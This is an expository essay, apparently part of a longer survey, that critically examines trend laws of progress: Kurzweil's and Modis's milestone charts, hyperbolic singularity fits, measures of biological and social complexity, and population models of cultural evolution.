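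The test used today's patent classes throughout, but a forecaster in 2002 would not have known which new fields would need classes of their own. Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not account for the emergence of breakthrough technologies.

### When connections slow progress

Connections between the components of a single product can make the product harder to improve. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) model a product as a set of components, each with a cost. An inventor picks a component at random and tries a new version, which also changes the cost of every component that depends on it. The inventor keeps the change only if it lowers the total cost of the affected components.

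If a single component's possible costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and its current cost is c, a new version has a probability c of being cheaper, and a cheaper one costs c/2 on average. The expected saving per attempt is therefore c²/2, which shrinks quickly as the cost falls, and after m attempts the cost is roughly proportional to 1/m. If each change affects d components, they all have to turn out well together, which is much less likely, and the cost is then proportional to m^(−1/d).

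Each doubling of attempts cuts the cost by 50 per cent when d is 1, by 21 per cent when d is 3 and by 7 per cent when d is 10. If attempts increase in step with cumulative production, this is Wright's law, and in the model differences in d would explain why some experience curves are steeper than others. The total number of components does not affect the long-run rate.

In real products, some components affect many more parts than others. The hardest ones to change improve most slowly and come to make up most of the cost. The same trial-and-error process can then produce either jumps or a smooth curve. If a single component dominates, the cost stays flat for long periods and drops suddenly when somebody improves it. If several equally difficult components remain, their separate drops average out into a steady trend.

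McNerney and colleagues proposed ways to test this but ran none of them. Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, later tested the main prediction on 27 technologies, which improved by between 3 and 65 per cent a year. They roughly measured interactions between parts by counting six words or word stems, including "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome", in about 100 highly cited patents for each technology. Aircraft had the highest count and CT scanners the lowest. Technologies whose patents used fewer of these words tended to improve faster, with a correlation of 0.56 between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count.

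A correlation of 0.56 accounts for just under a third of the variation in improvement rates. The word count is also an indirect measure, since patents in a mature field may discuss more problems because engineers have had longer to find them. Still, the result supports a prediction that McNerney and colleagues published eight years earlier, so it is stronger evidence than a curve fitted to the data afterwards.

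### One curve or many linked ones

In Basnet and Magee's theory, all technologies draw on one growing pool of ideas, but each converts those ideas into better performance at its own rate, which is lower when the technology's parts interact more. Faster growth in the pool would speed up every technology, but they would still improve at different rates.

Pichler and colleagues reach a similar result with an example of two technologies whose research efforts grow by 2 and 5 per cent a year. Without links, the technologies grow at those same rates. If each technology draws equally on itself and the other, they grow by 2.75 and 4.25 per cent. Doubling the growth of research effort in the slower field to 4 per cent then raises the rates to 4.25 and 4.75 per cent. The links bring the growth rates closer together, but the rates still differ because research efforts grow at different rates.

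Feedback among technologies may also be spreading. Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues (2018), in *Technology networks*, find a growing group of patent fields that benefit from one another's inventions. But in *Toward a new AI winter?*, a theoretical study from 2025, innovations spreading through a network of dependent technologies cause chaotic cycles of boom and bust.

The evidence therefore favours many linked curves over a single law. The combined curve can look smooth because differences among hundreds of fields average out, but its shape depends on how fast research grows, as Weitzman's argument also implies. In the model of Pichler and colleagues, halving the growth of research effort in every field would eventually halve the growth of knowledge, no matter how many combinations remained untried.

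## Lists of historical milestones as evidence of acceleration

US patent records cover less than two centuries, which is too short to test whether progress has been accelerating since the first stone tools or the first living cells. For such long periods, researchers often use a milestone list, a dated list of major events in evolution or history. They measure the gap between each event and the next, and treat shorter gaps as evidence of faster change. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) gives two billion years between the origin of life and the first complex cells, and 14 years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

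The milestones range from billions of years ago to a few years ago, so the usual chart has two logarithmic axes. The horizontal axis shows the age of each milestone, and the vertical axis shows the gap to the next. If milestones arrive at a steady pace, the points form a flat line. If they happened 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago, the gaps are 400, 200 and 100 years, and the points form a straight line with a slope of 1, because the gap halves each time the age halves.

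### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, attributes the shrinking gaps between milestones to two feedbacks. The methods from each stage speed up the next, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. People also invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself increases. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles about every decade, and that the twenty-first century will therefore bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2000 rate. A constant doubling time of ten years would give about 15,000.

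Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computing. He plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, and found that it doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. These machines used five successive technologies, from mechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors to chips. He argues that each technology follows an S-curve, and that when it runs out of potential another replaces it, so overall growth stays exponential.

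A series of S-curves can add up to an exponential, but only if the curves keep getting bigger. Suppose a new technology arrives every ten years. If each adds twice as much performance as the last, the total eventually doubles every decade. If each adds the same amount, the total grows in a straight line. If the additions first grow and then shrink, the total follows one large S-curve. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis expects this last outcome. His *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) cites the discovery of the stable chemical elements in four waves over three centuries and the spread of Italian railways in three waves. Kurzweil's law therefore depends on the sizes of future S-curves, which the existence of past ones does not determine.

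In his 2005 book, Kurzweil extended the argument to the whole history of life. He plotted milestones he had chosen himself on logarithmic axes and got a reasonably straight line. A second chart combined fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and showed a thicker band with the same slope. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil expects AI to do everything a human can by 2029 and the singularity, which he regards as inevitable under his law, to follow by 2045.

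### Why the straight line is not an exponential

Exponential acceleration would not produce the straight line in Kurzweil's charts. If the pace of progress had doubled every decade throughout history, it would have been 2^100, or about 10^30, times slower a thousand years ago. Milestones that come ten years apart today would have come about 10^31 years apart then, which is far longer than the age of the universe. Kurzweil says that the doubling time has shrunk, but a curve with a shrinking doubling time rises faster than an exponential.

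Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, identified the curve as a hyperbola. He took the milestones that Modis had compiled and Kurzweil had charted, and defined the pace of change y as one divided by the gap to the next event. The best fit was

y = 2.054 / (2029 − t),

where t is the calendar year, with an R² of 0.999. The pace becomes infinite in 2029. Apart from the constants, this is the formula von Foerster used for world population.

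The same milestone dates can fit both an exponential and a hyperbolic curve. If each gap is half as long as the one before, the pace doubles with every milestone, which is exponential growth when counted by milestone. But gaps of 100, 50, 25 years and so on add up to only 200 years, so the pace is hyperbolic when plotted against calendar time and would become infinite at the end of those 200 years. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov applied this reasoning to his own list of 20 turning points, from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. He found that each gap was on average 2.67 times shorter than the one before, which put the end of the series in 2004.

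Korotayev also fitted his hyperbola to Panov's list and obtained a singularity in 2027. He considers the agreement with 2029 striking because Panov and Modis worked independently and shared no sources. Modis used Western works, and Panov used mostly Russian ones. Their lists also differ a good deal. For example, Panov dates the first use of fire to about 650,000 years ago and Modis to 325,000. But Panov calculated a date of 2004 from the same list that gave Korotayev 2027, so the result depends heavily on the method. Korotayev calls the near-match with von Foerster's date largely a coincidence.

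The equation also implies dates for the next milestones. The gap after the Internet in 1995 should be 34/2.054, or about 17 years, and the following gaps about 9, 4 and 2 years. Milestones as important as the industrial revolution would therefore fall in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026 or 2027. Korotayev does not expect this pace, because he argues that the hyperbola marks a turning point, as it did for population, and that the slowdown began a few decades before the singularity date.

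### A singularity that is always now

In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum asked why, on Kurzweil's chart, the singularity had not already arrived. The line slopes down towards a gap of zero between milestones at the present day, not forty years later. Kurzweil replied that a line on two logarithmic axes cannot validly be extended, and that such a projection needs a chart with an ordinary time axis. That answers Drum, but it also means that the milestone chart cannot be used to date the singularity.

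The writer Kevin Kelly objected in The Technium, his online book in progress, that any chart of this type puts the singularity at "now". This is slightly too strong, since steady progress would give a flat line, but a line that slopes down towards the right will always reach zero at the date its maker chose as the present. The gap between one recorded event and the next also can't be longer than the time from the first event to the present, so the most recent gaps must be short. Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that by the singularity he means a horizon that is difficult to see beyond, like that of a black hole, not a point of infinity.

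### Modis's bell curve

Modis draws the opposite conclusion from similar data. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, lists 14 milestones from the domestication of fire to AI and tries to calculate how much complexity each added. He defines a milestone's importance as the gain in complexity multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumes that all 14 are equally important, which gives

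gain = I / gap,

where I is the same constant for every milestone. The table sets I to 1.

| Milestone | Next milestone | Gap in years | Gain | Gain relative to fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | *Homo sapiens* and speech | 400,000 | 0.0000025 | 1 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | Internet | 46 | 0.022 | 8,700 |
| Internet, genome sequencing | AI | 28 | 0.036 | 14,300 |

By this calculation, the Internet added about 14,000 times as much complexity as fire. Modis got this figure by dividing 400,000 by 28, without measuring the complexity of any society. If fire were a thousand times more important than the Internet, the ratio would fall to 14.

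Modis then fits the gains with the slope of a logistic curve, which is bell-shaped:

gain = α·M / [(1 + e^(−α(x − x₀)))·(1 + e^(α(x − x₀)))].

Here x is the milestone's number in the list, M is the total gain over the whole process, α sets the steepness, and x₀ is the position of the peak. His values are 0.185 for M, 0.812 for α and 13.7 for x₀, so complexity rises fastest between the Internet (number 13) and AI (number 14). The fit has an R² of 0.98. For AI the curve gives a gain of 0.037, which corresponds to a gap of 27 years, so if the AI milestone is dated to 2023, the next one falls in 2050.

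The high R² comes mostly from four points. Modis fitted 13 gains, but the first nine are each less than a tenth of the largest, so they hardly affect the fit on this scale. That leaves four points to determine three constants. The fitted peak also lies just beyond the last point. Sandberg and colleagues found that S-curve fits tend to put the peak there even when growth has much further to go.

Using the milestone's number instead of its date also makes the curve hard to interpret, because the number rises by one whether 400,000 years pass or 28. If complexity follows the bell curve down again, the gaps will lengthen in roughly the reverse order, and by milestone 27 the wait for the next one will be more than 300,000 years. This symmetry comes from the formula, and nothing in the history of technology suggests it.

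### How the forecasts changed

Modis deserves credit for publishing forecasts that others could check. His original 2002 study used 28 milestones, starting with the Big Bang. Both an exponential and a logistic fitted the gains reasonably well, but they implied different dates for the next milestones. In the 2012 version, the exponential gave 2009, 2015 and 2018, with infinite change in 2022, give or take a year. The logistic gave 2033 and 2078.

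About twenty years after the first study, Modis compared the exponential and logistic forecasts in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. The exponential had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he judged that none had occurred. He took this as support for the logistic and suggested that the milestone it predicted for 2033 might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

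In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) already counts AI as the fourteenth milestone and expects the next in 2050–2052. The 2026 paper dates AI to 2023 and places bioengineering and nanotechnology in the cluster around 2050, together with neuroscience and quantum computing. Modis has thus split the cluster expected in 2033 into two parts, one 10 years early and the other 17 years late.

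If AI in 2023 is the right milestone, neither curve predicted its date very well. The exponential curve predicted a gap of 13 or 14 years after the Internet in 1995, and the logistic curve predicted 38. The actual gap was 28 years, so the logistic curve was closer. The new bell curve did not predict AI's arrival, because it was fitted to data that include this gap.

The test also depended on what Modis himself counted as a milestone. In 2012 he mentioned a suggestion to include Facebook, and doubted whether people a thousand years from now would know what it was. His 2026 list includes social media in the same milestone as AI. Someone who chose the iPhone, which Apple released in 2007, could have reported the exponential's first forecast as a success. A fair test would have needed a rule for recognising milestones, fixed in 2002.

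Even the dates given for ancient events change from one list to the next. The 2012 list puts the beginning of spoken language about 2.2 million years ago and the domestication of fire 325,000 years ago. The 2026 list reverses their order, with fire 700,000 years ago and speech 300,000 years ago. The 400,000-year gap at the start of Modis's latest calculation therefore does not appear in his earlier one.

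### A list with no acceleration

Recent events are easier to remember and better documented, so a list of milestones may become more crowded towards the present even if progress is steady. A simple simulation shows how large this effect could be.

Suppose one equally important event happened every year for the past 700,000 years, and the chance that a historian lists an event is one divided by its age in years. An event from 10 years ago would have a 1 in 10 chance of being listed, and one from 100,000 years ago a 1 in 100,000 chance. The list would contain about 14 events on average, as many as Modis's.

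Under this rule, the next event on the list is equally likely to fall in any later year, so its age is a random percentage of the previous event's age. The percentages used for the table below are successive pairs of digits of π after the decimal point (14, 15, 92, 65 and so on). Starting from an event 700,000 years ago, the next is 14 per cent of that age, or 98,000 years ago, and the one after is 15 per cent of 98,000, or 14,700 years ago. Modis's ages are in years before 2000.

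| Entry | Age in Modis's list | Gap | Age in simulated list | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700,000 | 400,000 | 700,000 | 602,000 |
| 2 | 300,000 | 200,000 | 98,000 | 83,300 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 60,000 | 14,700 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 40,000 | 29,930 | 13,500 | 4,700 |
| 5 | 10,070 | 4,620 | 8,800 | 5,700 |
| 6 | 5,450 | 2,914 | 3,080 | 340 |
| 7 | 2,536 | 1,121 | 2,740 | 580 |
| 8 | 1,415 | 928 | 2,160 | 1,500 |
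| 9 | 487 | 287 | 690 | 430 |
| 10 | 200 | 103 | 260 | 140 |
| 11 | 97 | 46 | 120 | 90 |
| 12 | 51 | 46 | 31 | 18 |
| 13 | 5 | 28 | 14 | 8 |

On a log-log plot, the simulated points have a slope of 0.98 and an R² of 0.94. A reader who did not know their origin would conclude that the pace of change had risen about 70,000-fold, although it was constant. The fit is close partly because an event's age is the sum of all the gaps after it, so the same numbers appear on both axes. For the same reason, Korotayev's R² of 0.999 is less impressive than it looks.

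The gaps between Modis's milestones shrink more evenly than the simulated ones, probably partly because of how he built his list. For the 2002 study, he gathered 302 events and merged those with similar dates into 28 clusters, which removes most of the very short gaps.

The simulation does not prove that progress has been steady, because nobody knows how quickly historians' attention fades. If an event's chance of inclusion fell only with the square root of its age, steady progress would give a slope of about 0.5, and real acceleration would have to account for the rest. But a milestone list can't be used to separate the two effects. Modis concedes in an afterthought to his 2012 chapter that fading memory alone would be enough to explain the pattern.

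Compilers also divide recent history more finely than the distant past. Kurzweil counts the computer and the personal computer as separate events. In Modis's older list, one milestone covers the first vertebrates, trees, insects and reptiles, which evolved over more than a hundred million years. Panov's list includes both the collapse of the Communist bloc and the extinction of the dinosaurs as milestones.

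Kurzweil's chart of biological evolution has a related problem. Its entries include mammals, primates, apes, the genus *Homo*, *Homo sapiens* and *Homo sapiens sapiens*, which are successively smaller groups that include humans. Each group is necessarily younger than the one that contains it. A similar list for the house cat would include mammals, carnivores, the cat family and the genus *Felis*, and its dates would also approach the present, whether or not evolution had sped up.

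### Whether agreement between lists helps

Kurzweil replies that the straight line does not depend on his choice of events, because lists from many sources show the same acceleration. This rules out one explanation, that he picked events to produce the line, since the compilers chose different events for different purposes and most had no theory of acceleration to defend.

However, the fifteen lists are not all independent. Two of those on Kurzweil's chart are by Modis, who says that only twelve of the fifteen timelines in his own collection were independent. One came without dates, so he added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. The other lists strongly influenced both. Another source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Only Sagan's list gave dates for the whole period from the Big Bang to the twentieth century.

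Even fifteen fully independent lists could share a bias, because all the compilers lived in the twentieth century or later and knew more about recent events than about ancient ones. Adding lists reduces the errors that differ between compilers, but not the error they have in common. The same objection applies to the close agreement between Panov's list and Modis's.

Comparing lists from different centuries would be a better test. If Korotayev's equation is right, a historian writing in 1900 should have found recent milestones about 60 years apart and a singularity more than a century away. If the pattern comes from how people remember the past, the milestones should have crowded together just before 1900, and the singularity should have seemed close. The American historian Henry Adams attempted a calculation of this kind in 1909. Korotayev reports that one version put the singularity in 1921,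 twelve years later, and another in 2025.

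## Whether complexity has a measurable upward trend

Modis calculated complexity from the gaps between milestones, so his figures can't show whether complexity rose independently of those gaps. Testing this requires a measure researchers can apply to each organism or society separately.

The biologist Daniel McShea argues that the usual story of evolution, from bacteria through simple animals to humans, does not follow a consistent measure. *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution* (McShea 1996) discusses a 1969 list of steps in that story. In the early steps, small units become parts of larger ones, as when self-copying molecules became parts of cells. But animals with organs are not parts of animals with nervous systems, so the later steps must follow some other standard. McShea suspects that the standard is similarity to humans.

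### Parts, energy and function

McShea defines complexity as the number of different types of parts or interactions in a system. A wrecked car is therefore complex even though it does nothing. He accepts this oddity because it keeps complexity separate from usefulness, so researchers can test whether the two are correlated.

The number of types of parts is only one of McShea's four kinds of complexity. Another is the number of levels at which parts sit inside larger wholes, such as cells in an animal and animals in a colony. The other two are the number of interactions that build an organism and the number of levels in those interactions. The four kinds need not rise together, and McShea sees no useful way to combine them into a single score.

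The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, in *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver*, instead proposes measuring complexity by the energy flowing through a system each second, divided by its mass. The Sun gives off about 0.0002 watts per kilogram. A resting person uses about 100 watts and weighs perhaps 70 kilograms, which gives 1.4 watts per kilogram, about 7,000 times the Sun's figure.

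This measure has the same units for stars, animals and economies, but some of its rankings are strange. Small mammals use more energy per kilogram than large ones, so a mouse scores nearly eight times as high as a person. A 60-watt incandescent bulb weighing 30 grams scores more than a thousand times as high as a person. An LED bulb gives the same light with much less power, so it scores lower than the incandescent bulb even though it contains more electronics. Chaisson himself cautions that the link between energy flow and complexity has limits, as Solis notes in *Reexamining “Free Energy Rate Density” as a Complexity Metric*.

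Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, measure how rare it is for a system to perform a task well. If F is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform the task at least as well as the one in question, its functional information in bits is

I = −log₂(F).

Functional information is about 10 bits if one configuration in 1,000 does the task well enough, and about 20 bits if one in a million does. A chain of ten RNA letters has 4^10, or about a million, possible sequences, so its functional information can't exceed 20 bits for any task.

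Wong and colleagues propose a law that functional information increases whenever many configurations of a system undergo selection for a function. This is nearly true by definition, because selection for a function keeps the configurations that perform it better, and those are usually rarer. The more substantial claim is that such selection also occurs in non-living systems such as stars and minerals.

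Calculating functional information requires knowing how well every possible configuration would perform, which Wong and colleagues concede is not feasible for most complex systems. The measure also depends on the chosen function. A microbe that sheds genes to copy itself faster loses some functions but may gain functional information for fast copying.

Wong and colleagues suggest testing their idea on Saturn's moon Titan. Graphene, a form of carbon, could store hydrogen there and help replace the methane that sunlight destroys in the atmosphere. Graphene would then help sustain the chemistry that produces it. NASA's planned Dragonfly mission could look for graphene, though Wong and colleagues call its presence speculative. Finding it would support the proposed methane cycle, but it would not show how Titan's functional information had changed over time.

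### How the maximum can rise by chance

Even with a good measure, an increase in the complexity of the most complex organism does not show that evolution favours complexity. McShea distinguishes driven trends from passive ones. In a driven trend, lineages tend to become more complex, so increases outnumber decreases. In a passive trend, increases and decreases are equally common, but a lower limit stops the simplest lineages from becoming simpler, so the group can spread only upwards. Life has such a limit because an organism needs a minimum number of parts to survive and reproduce.

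In a simple example of a passive trend, a group starts as one lineage at level 1, the lowest possible level of complexity. At each step, every lineage splits into two branches, one that moves up a level and one that moves down. A branch that would fall below level 1 stays at level 1.

| Step | Lineages | Minimum | Mean | Maximum | Share at level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 100% |
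| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1.8 | 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 2.2 | 5 | 38% |
| 6 | 64 | 1 | 2.5 | 7 | 31% |
| 8 | 256 | 1 | 2.8 | 9 | 27% |

Maximum complexity rises by one level at every step, even though lineages above level 1 are no more likely to rise than to fall. A historian in the lineage at level 9 would see that its ancestors had risen eight times in a row, and might well conclude that progress was a law.

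### McShea's tests

One test is whether the minimum complexity in a growing group rises. If it does, the trend is probably driven, but a stable minimum is less informative. Suppose in the example one branch moved up at each step and the other did not move. The trend would clearly be driven, because no lineage would ever fall, but after eight steps the minimum would still be 1 and the maximum 9. Only the mean would differ, at 5 instead of 2.8.

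A more direct test compares ancestors with their descendants. In the passive example, 128 branches rise between steps 7 and 8, 93 fall and 35 stay at the lower limit, level 1. Counting all of them would wrongly suggest an upward tendency. Among branches whose ancestors were above level 1, 93 rise and 93 fall. McShea therefore applies the test to lineages far from the lower limit.

The last test uses skew, the lopsidedness of a distribution. In the passive example, most lineages are near the bottom and a few form a long upper tail. The one lineage at level 5 after four steps has 16 descendants four steps later, spread symmetrically around level 5: one at level 1, four at level 3, six at level 5, four at level 7 and one at level 9. If subgroups far from the limit have the same long upper tail as the whole group, the limit can't be the cause of the tail, and the trend is probably driven.

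The tests can give different results at different scales. Complexity can also spread because complex lineages split more often or die out less often, even if no lineage tends to become more complex. *Approaches to Macroevolution* points out that McShea's driven category leaves out this case.

### What the fossils and living animals show

McShea reviewed the evidence for animals. The table gives some of the main cases.

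| Group | Measure | Change over time | Kind of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| All animals | Types of cell | Maximum rose, minimum stayed at one | Unclear |
| Aquatic arthropods | Types of leg pair | Mean and maximum rose, then levelled off | Probably driven at first, as the minimum rose for a while |
| Ammonoids (extinct shellfish) | Folds in the seams of the shell | Mean rose, then fell slightly | Probably passive |
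| Vertebrates | Differences between vertebrae | Rose from fish to mammals | Probably passive |
| Sponges | Living as joined units | Rose | Not tested |
| Corals | Share of genera forming colonies | Fell | Not tested |

The count of cell types is the only measure here that covers all animals, but it is seriously biased. Biologists have studied vertebrates, especially humans, much more closely than other animals, so they have probably distinguished more cell types in them. The counts also come from living species, so they would miss any ancient group that was once more complex. McShea adds that in most of the studies, researchers could have foreseen a trend before measuring it, which may have influenced which group they chose to study. He concluded that the evidence supported only "an emphatic agnosticism".

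His own comparison of backbones covered squirrels, ruminants, camels, whales and pangolins, with ancestors and descendants about 30 million years apart. Most pairs showed no significant change in either direction, according to Discover's *Onward and Upward?*.

A much larger study, *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals* (Li, Brinkworth and colleagues, 2023), scored the complexity of the backbones of 1,136 living mammal species and used the family tree to estimate their ancestors' scores. Increases significantly outnumbered decreases, which suggests a driven trend. But skew within subgroups made up only a quarter to a third of the total skew, so Li and colleagues concluded that the trend was mainly passive, with some driven component.

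Estimating ancestors from living species is risky when a trend may exist, because a change shared by every surviving lineage can be undetectable in the comparison. The score is also debatable because it is higher when vertebrae are spread more evenly among the regions of the spine. An armadillo with 7 neck, 9 chest and 5 lower-back vertebrae scores 0.92, while a sloth with 6, 23 and 3 scores 0.67, despite having eleven more vertebrae.

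*Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* applies McShea's tests to bacterial genomes and claims to find a driven trend. Li and colleagues knew of only one earlier study that had found such a trend, in the specialisation of crustacean limbs. *Quantifying the configurational complexity of biological systems*, by contrast, finds that older genera in a small sample of trilobites tended to be more complex than younger ones. *Macroevolutionary dynamics of gene family gain and loss* finds that the diversity of gene families in the ancestry of complex organisms rose to a peak and then declined. These results fit the view that complexity has changed differently in different groups better than the view that one process acts on all life.

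The clearest rise is in levels of organisation, from simple cells to complex cells, many-celled organisms and colonies. McShea (2021) calls the evidence for a rising maximum unambiguous but says the cause is unknown. A rising maximum shows only that the range has expanded, which could happen passively. There is also some evidence that when a new level appears, the lower-level units that form it lose types of parts.

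### Scores for whole societies

Researchers can make the same comparisons in culture. *Graphic complexity in writing systems* examines 102 cases in which one script gave rise to another and finds no significant tendency for the new script's characters to be more or less complex than the old one's.

Scoring an entire society is harder. Anthropologists long used four classes (bands, tribes, chiefdoms and states). Critics thought these were far too crude for such varied societies. Another common score counts the levels of authority above the local community. *Scaling human sociopolitical complexity* describes its use in the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a collection that now covers 1,264 societies.

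Seshat, a database of past societies, records many more features. In 2018 Peter Turchin and colleagues used it to study 414 societies from 30 regions over the past 10,000 years. The regions span every inhabited continent and include places where large states developed early, late and in between. The researchers combined 51 variables into nine measures: population, territory, size of the largest settlement, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, information systems such as writing, kinds of text, and money.

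Turchin and colleagues combined these nine measures into the single weighted score that accounted for the most variation in them, about 77 per cent. If every pair of measures were equally correlated, that correlation would be about 0.74. Societies that were large for their time usually had writing, officials and money, even in regions that had little or no contact with one another.

The 77 per cent figure is good evidence that the measures of social complexity are correlated, but weaker evidence that they have a single cause. Some of the measures are linked almost automatically, since a larger territory usually holds more people. The study also sampled societies in the same region every hundred years, so many data points are successive stages of one history. Two features that rise over the centuries for unrelated reasons will still be correlated. The figure also does not show an upward trend,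 because societies that gained and lost complexity along the same path would produce the same result.

Miranda and Freeman, in *The two types of society*, applied a clustering algorithm to the same 51 variables. They largely reproduced the earlier findings, but their results support a model in which societies settle into a limited number of configurations instead of lying evenly along one scale. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* also divides the path into stages, in which societies first grew in size, then developed better ways of handling information, and only then grew much larger.

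These studies confirm one another less than their number suggests, because many use the same data. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical research on history, found eight quantitative works on the evolution of social complexity, six of which used the Seshat database.

### Missing data and competing causes

Much of the information about early societies is missing. Turchin and colleagues filled the gaps by predicting missing values from known ones, and repeated the analysis many times with different predictions. This is a standard method, but it assumes that features were related in the same way in poorly documented societies as in well-documented ones. Historians have also objected that many of Seshat's entries force uncertain or disputed evidence into simple codes.

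A later Seshat study shows how much the handling of missing data can affect a result. In 2019 Harvey Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues reported in *Nature* that belief in moralising gods appeared after societies became complex. Critics found that the analysis had treated missing evidence of such beliefs as evidence of absence, which affected more than half the values. The result depended on that choice, and the team retracted the paper in 2021. The 2018 study handled missing data differently, so the retraction does not refute it.

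In 2022, Turchin and colleagues tested 17 possible drivers of social complexity, including farming, warfare and the need for public works, by checking which ones predicted later changes in complexity. The best model combined more productive agriculture with new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry. Predicting later changes is a better test than fitting totals because it can show which of two variables changed first. But 17 drivers allow 131,072 combinations, and some will fit well by chance. An unrecorded cause could also have led to both cavalry and larger states.

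Their 2021 study of military technology found that progress depended on world population, contact between regions, and key advances such as iron-working and horse riding. The size and government of the individual state mattered little. This fits the idea that inventions come from a large connected population and then spread. But world population rose through most of the period, so its effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that built up over time.

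### Do more people keep more complex tools?

Tools allow a more direct test of whether population drives complexity. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners do better by luck or insight, and a larger population has more of these. The average change in skill per generation is

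Δz = −α + β·(0.577 + ln N),

where N is the number of learners, α is how much skill a typical copy loses, and β is how widely copies vary. Skill improves only if N is above e^(α/β − 0.577). When α is eight times β, this takes about 1,700 people, and when it is nine times β, about 4,600. A slightly harder skill therefore needs a much larger population to keep it alive.

Henrich used the model to explain why technology became simpler in Tasmania, one of the isolated regions in Kremer's comparison. Once isolated, Tasmanians gradually stopped making bone tools and catching fish. Henrich argued that a population of a few thousand was too small to replace the skills it lost. But Tasmania is only one case, and Tasmanians may have dropped some tools because other food and clothing served them better.

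In a 2010 study, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten societies in Oceania. They counted types of tools for fishing and gathering seafood, which made the environments fairly comparable. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13 types, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Across the ten societies, one with twice the population of another tended to have about 20 per cent more types of tool. The correlation between population and number of tool types, both on logarithmic scales, is about 0.8, and still about 0.7 without Hawaii.

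In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found a similar pattern among 40 farming and herding groups. Larger populations had more tools and more complex ones, even after the researchers allowed for the risk of food shortages. They acknowledge that earlier tests had produced conflicting results.

In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity. They objected that people often learn from parents and neighbours instead of seeking out the best expert in the population. They also pointed to studies of hunter-gatherers that found no effect of population size, and to the lack of reliable population estimates for the prehistoric changes the theory was meant to explain.

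Henrich and several colleagues replied that the relevant number is how many people share ideas, which can differ greatly from the size of an ethnic group. A small band of hunter-gatherers may belong to a wide network. They also cited laboratory experiments in which larger groups were better at keeping or improving skills. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because researchers rarely know how far such networks extended. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* shows in simulations that the relevant number falls sharply when many people learn from one person, and that it can rise or fall depending on the kind of network.

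The models also differ in how strong an effect of population they predict. In Henrich's equation, each doubling of the population adds the same amount to progress per generation, whereas in Kremer's it doubles the growth rate of technology. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models groups that combine their inventions when they meet, and finds that small changes in population can have disproportionately large effects on the number of cultural traits. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* finds that population matters much less if complexity means that a technology's parts depend on one another, as in the model of McNerney and colleagues, than if it means that the technology is hard to copy.

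## The objection that trend laws cannot be proved wrong

Failed forecasts have rarely persuaded anyone to abandon a trend law. Von Foerster's population forecast was wrong, and Modis changed the dates of the milestones he had expected in 2033, but the hyperbola and the logistic curve still have supporters. Critics therefore suspect that no outcome could count against such laws. If progress speeds up, supporters say the law predicted it. If a technology stalls, they say the next one will take over, and if a predicted event fails to happen, they say it is late. A claim compatible with every outcome cannot help predict which one will occur, however closely its curve fits the past.

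### Popper on trends and laws

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (published as articles in 1944 and 1945 and as a book in 1957), Popper attacked the belief that history follows laws of development. He argued that a law states what always happens in given circumstances, whereas a trend describes a single period and does not become a law however long it lasts. A trend such as population growth, he said, could last for thousands of years and then change within a decade.

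Popper used a breaking thread to show how laws produce predictions. The law is that a thread of a certain structure breaks under any weight above one pound, and the initial conditions are that this thread has that structure and someone has hung two pounds on it. Together they imply that the thread will break. Without the weight, the law still holds but does not imply a break. Popper accepted that laws can explain trends in the same way. But according to a passage on the blog Farnam Street, an explained trend lasts only as long as its initial conditions, which may themselves be trends.

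A trend claim can therefore become a conditional prediction: if conditions C hold until year T, the measure y will stay within a stated distance of a stated curve. The forecaster has to name the conditions in advance and be able to check them independently of y. Wright's law comes close to this, because it predicts the cost of solar panels from the number produced. The prediction is wrong if production grows as assumed but the cost does not fall. If production stalls, the prediction no longer applies, and anyone who needed a price for 2030 is left without one. To be useful, a forecast therefore also has to predict whether its conditions will hold.

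For computing, the conditions include demand. Denning (2017) notes that supercomputer speed depends on at least eight technologies besides the chips, and that its growth may be slowing because the market for these machines is slowing.

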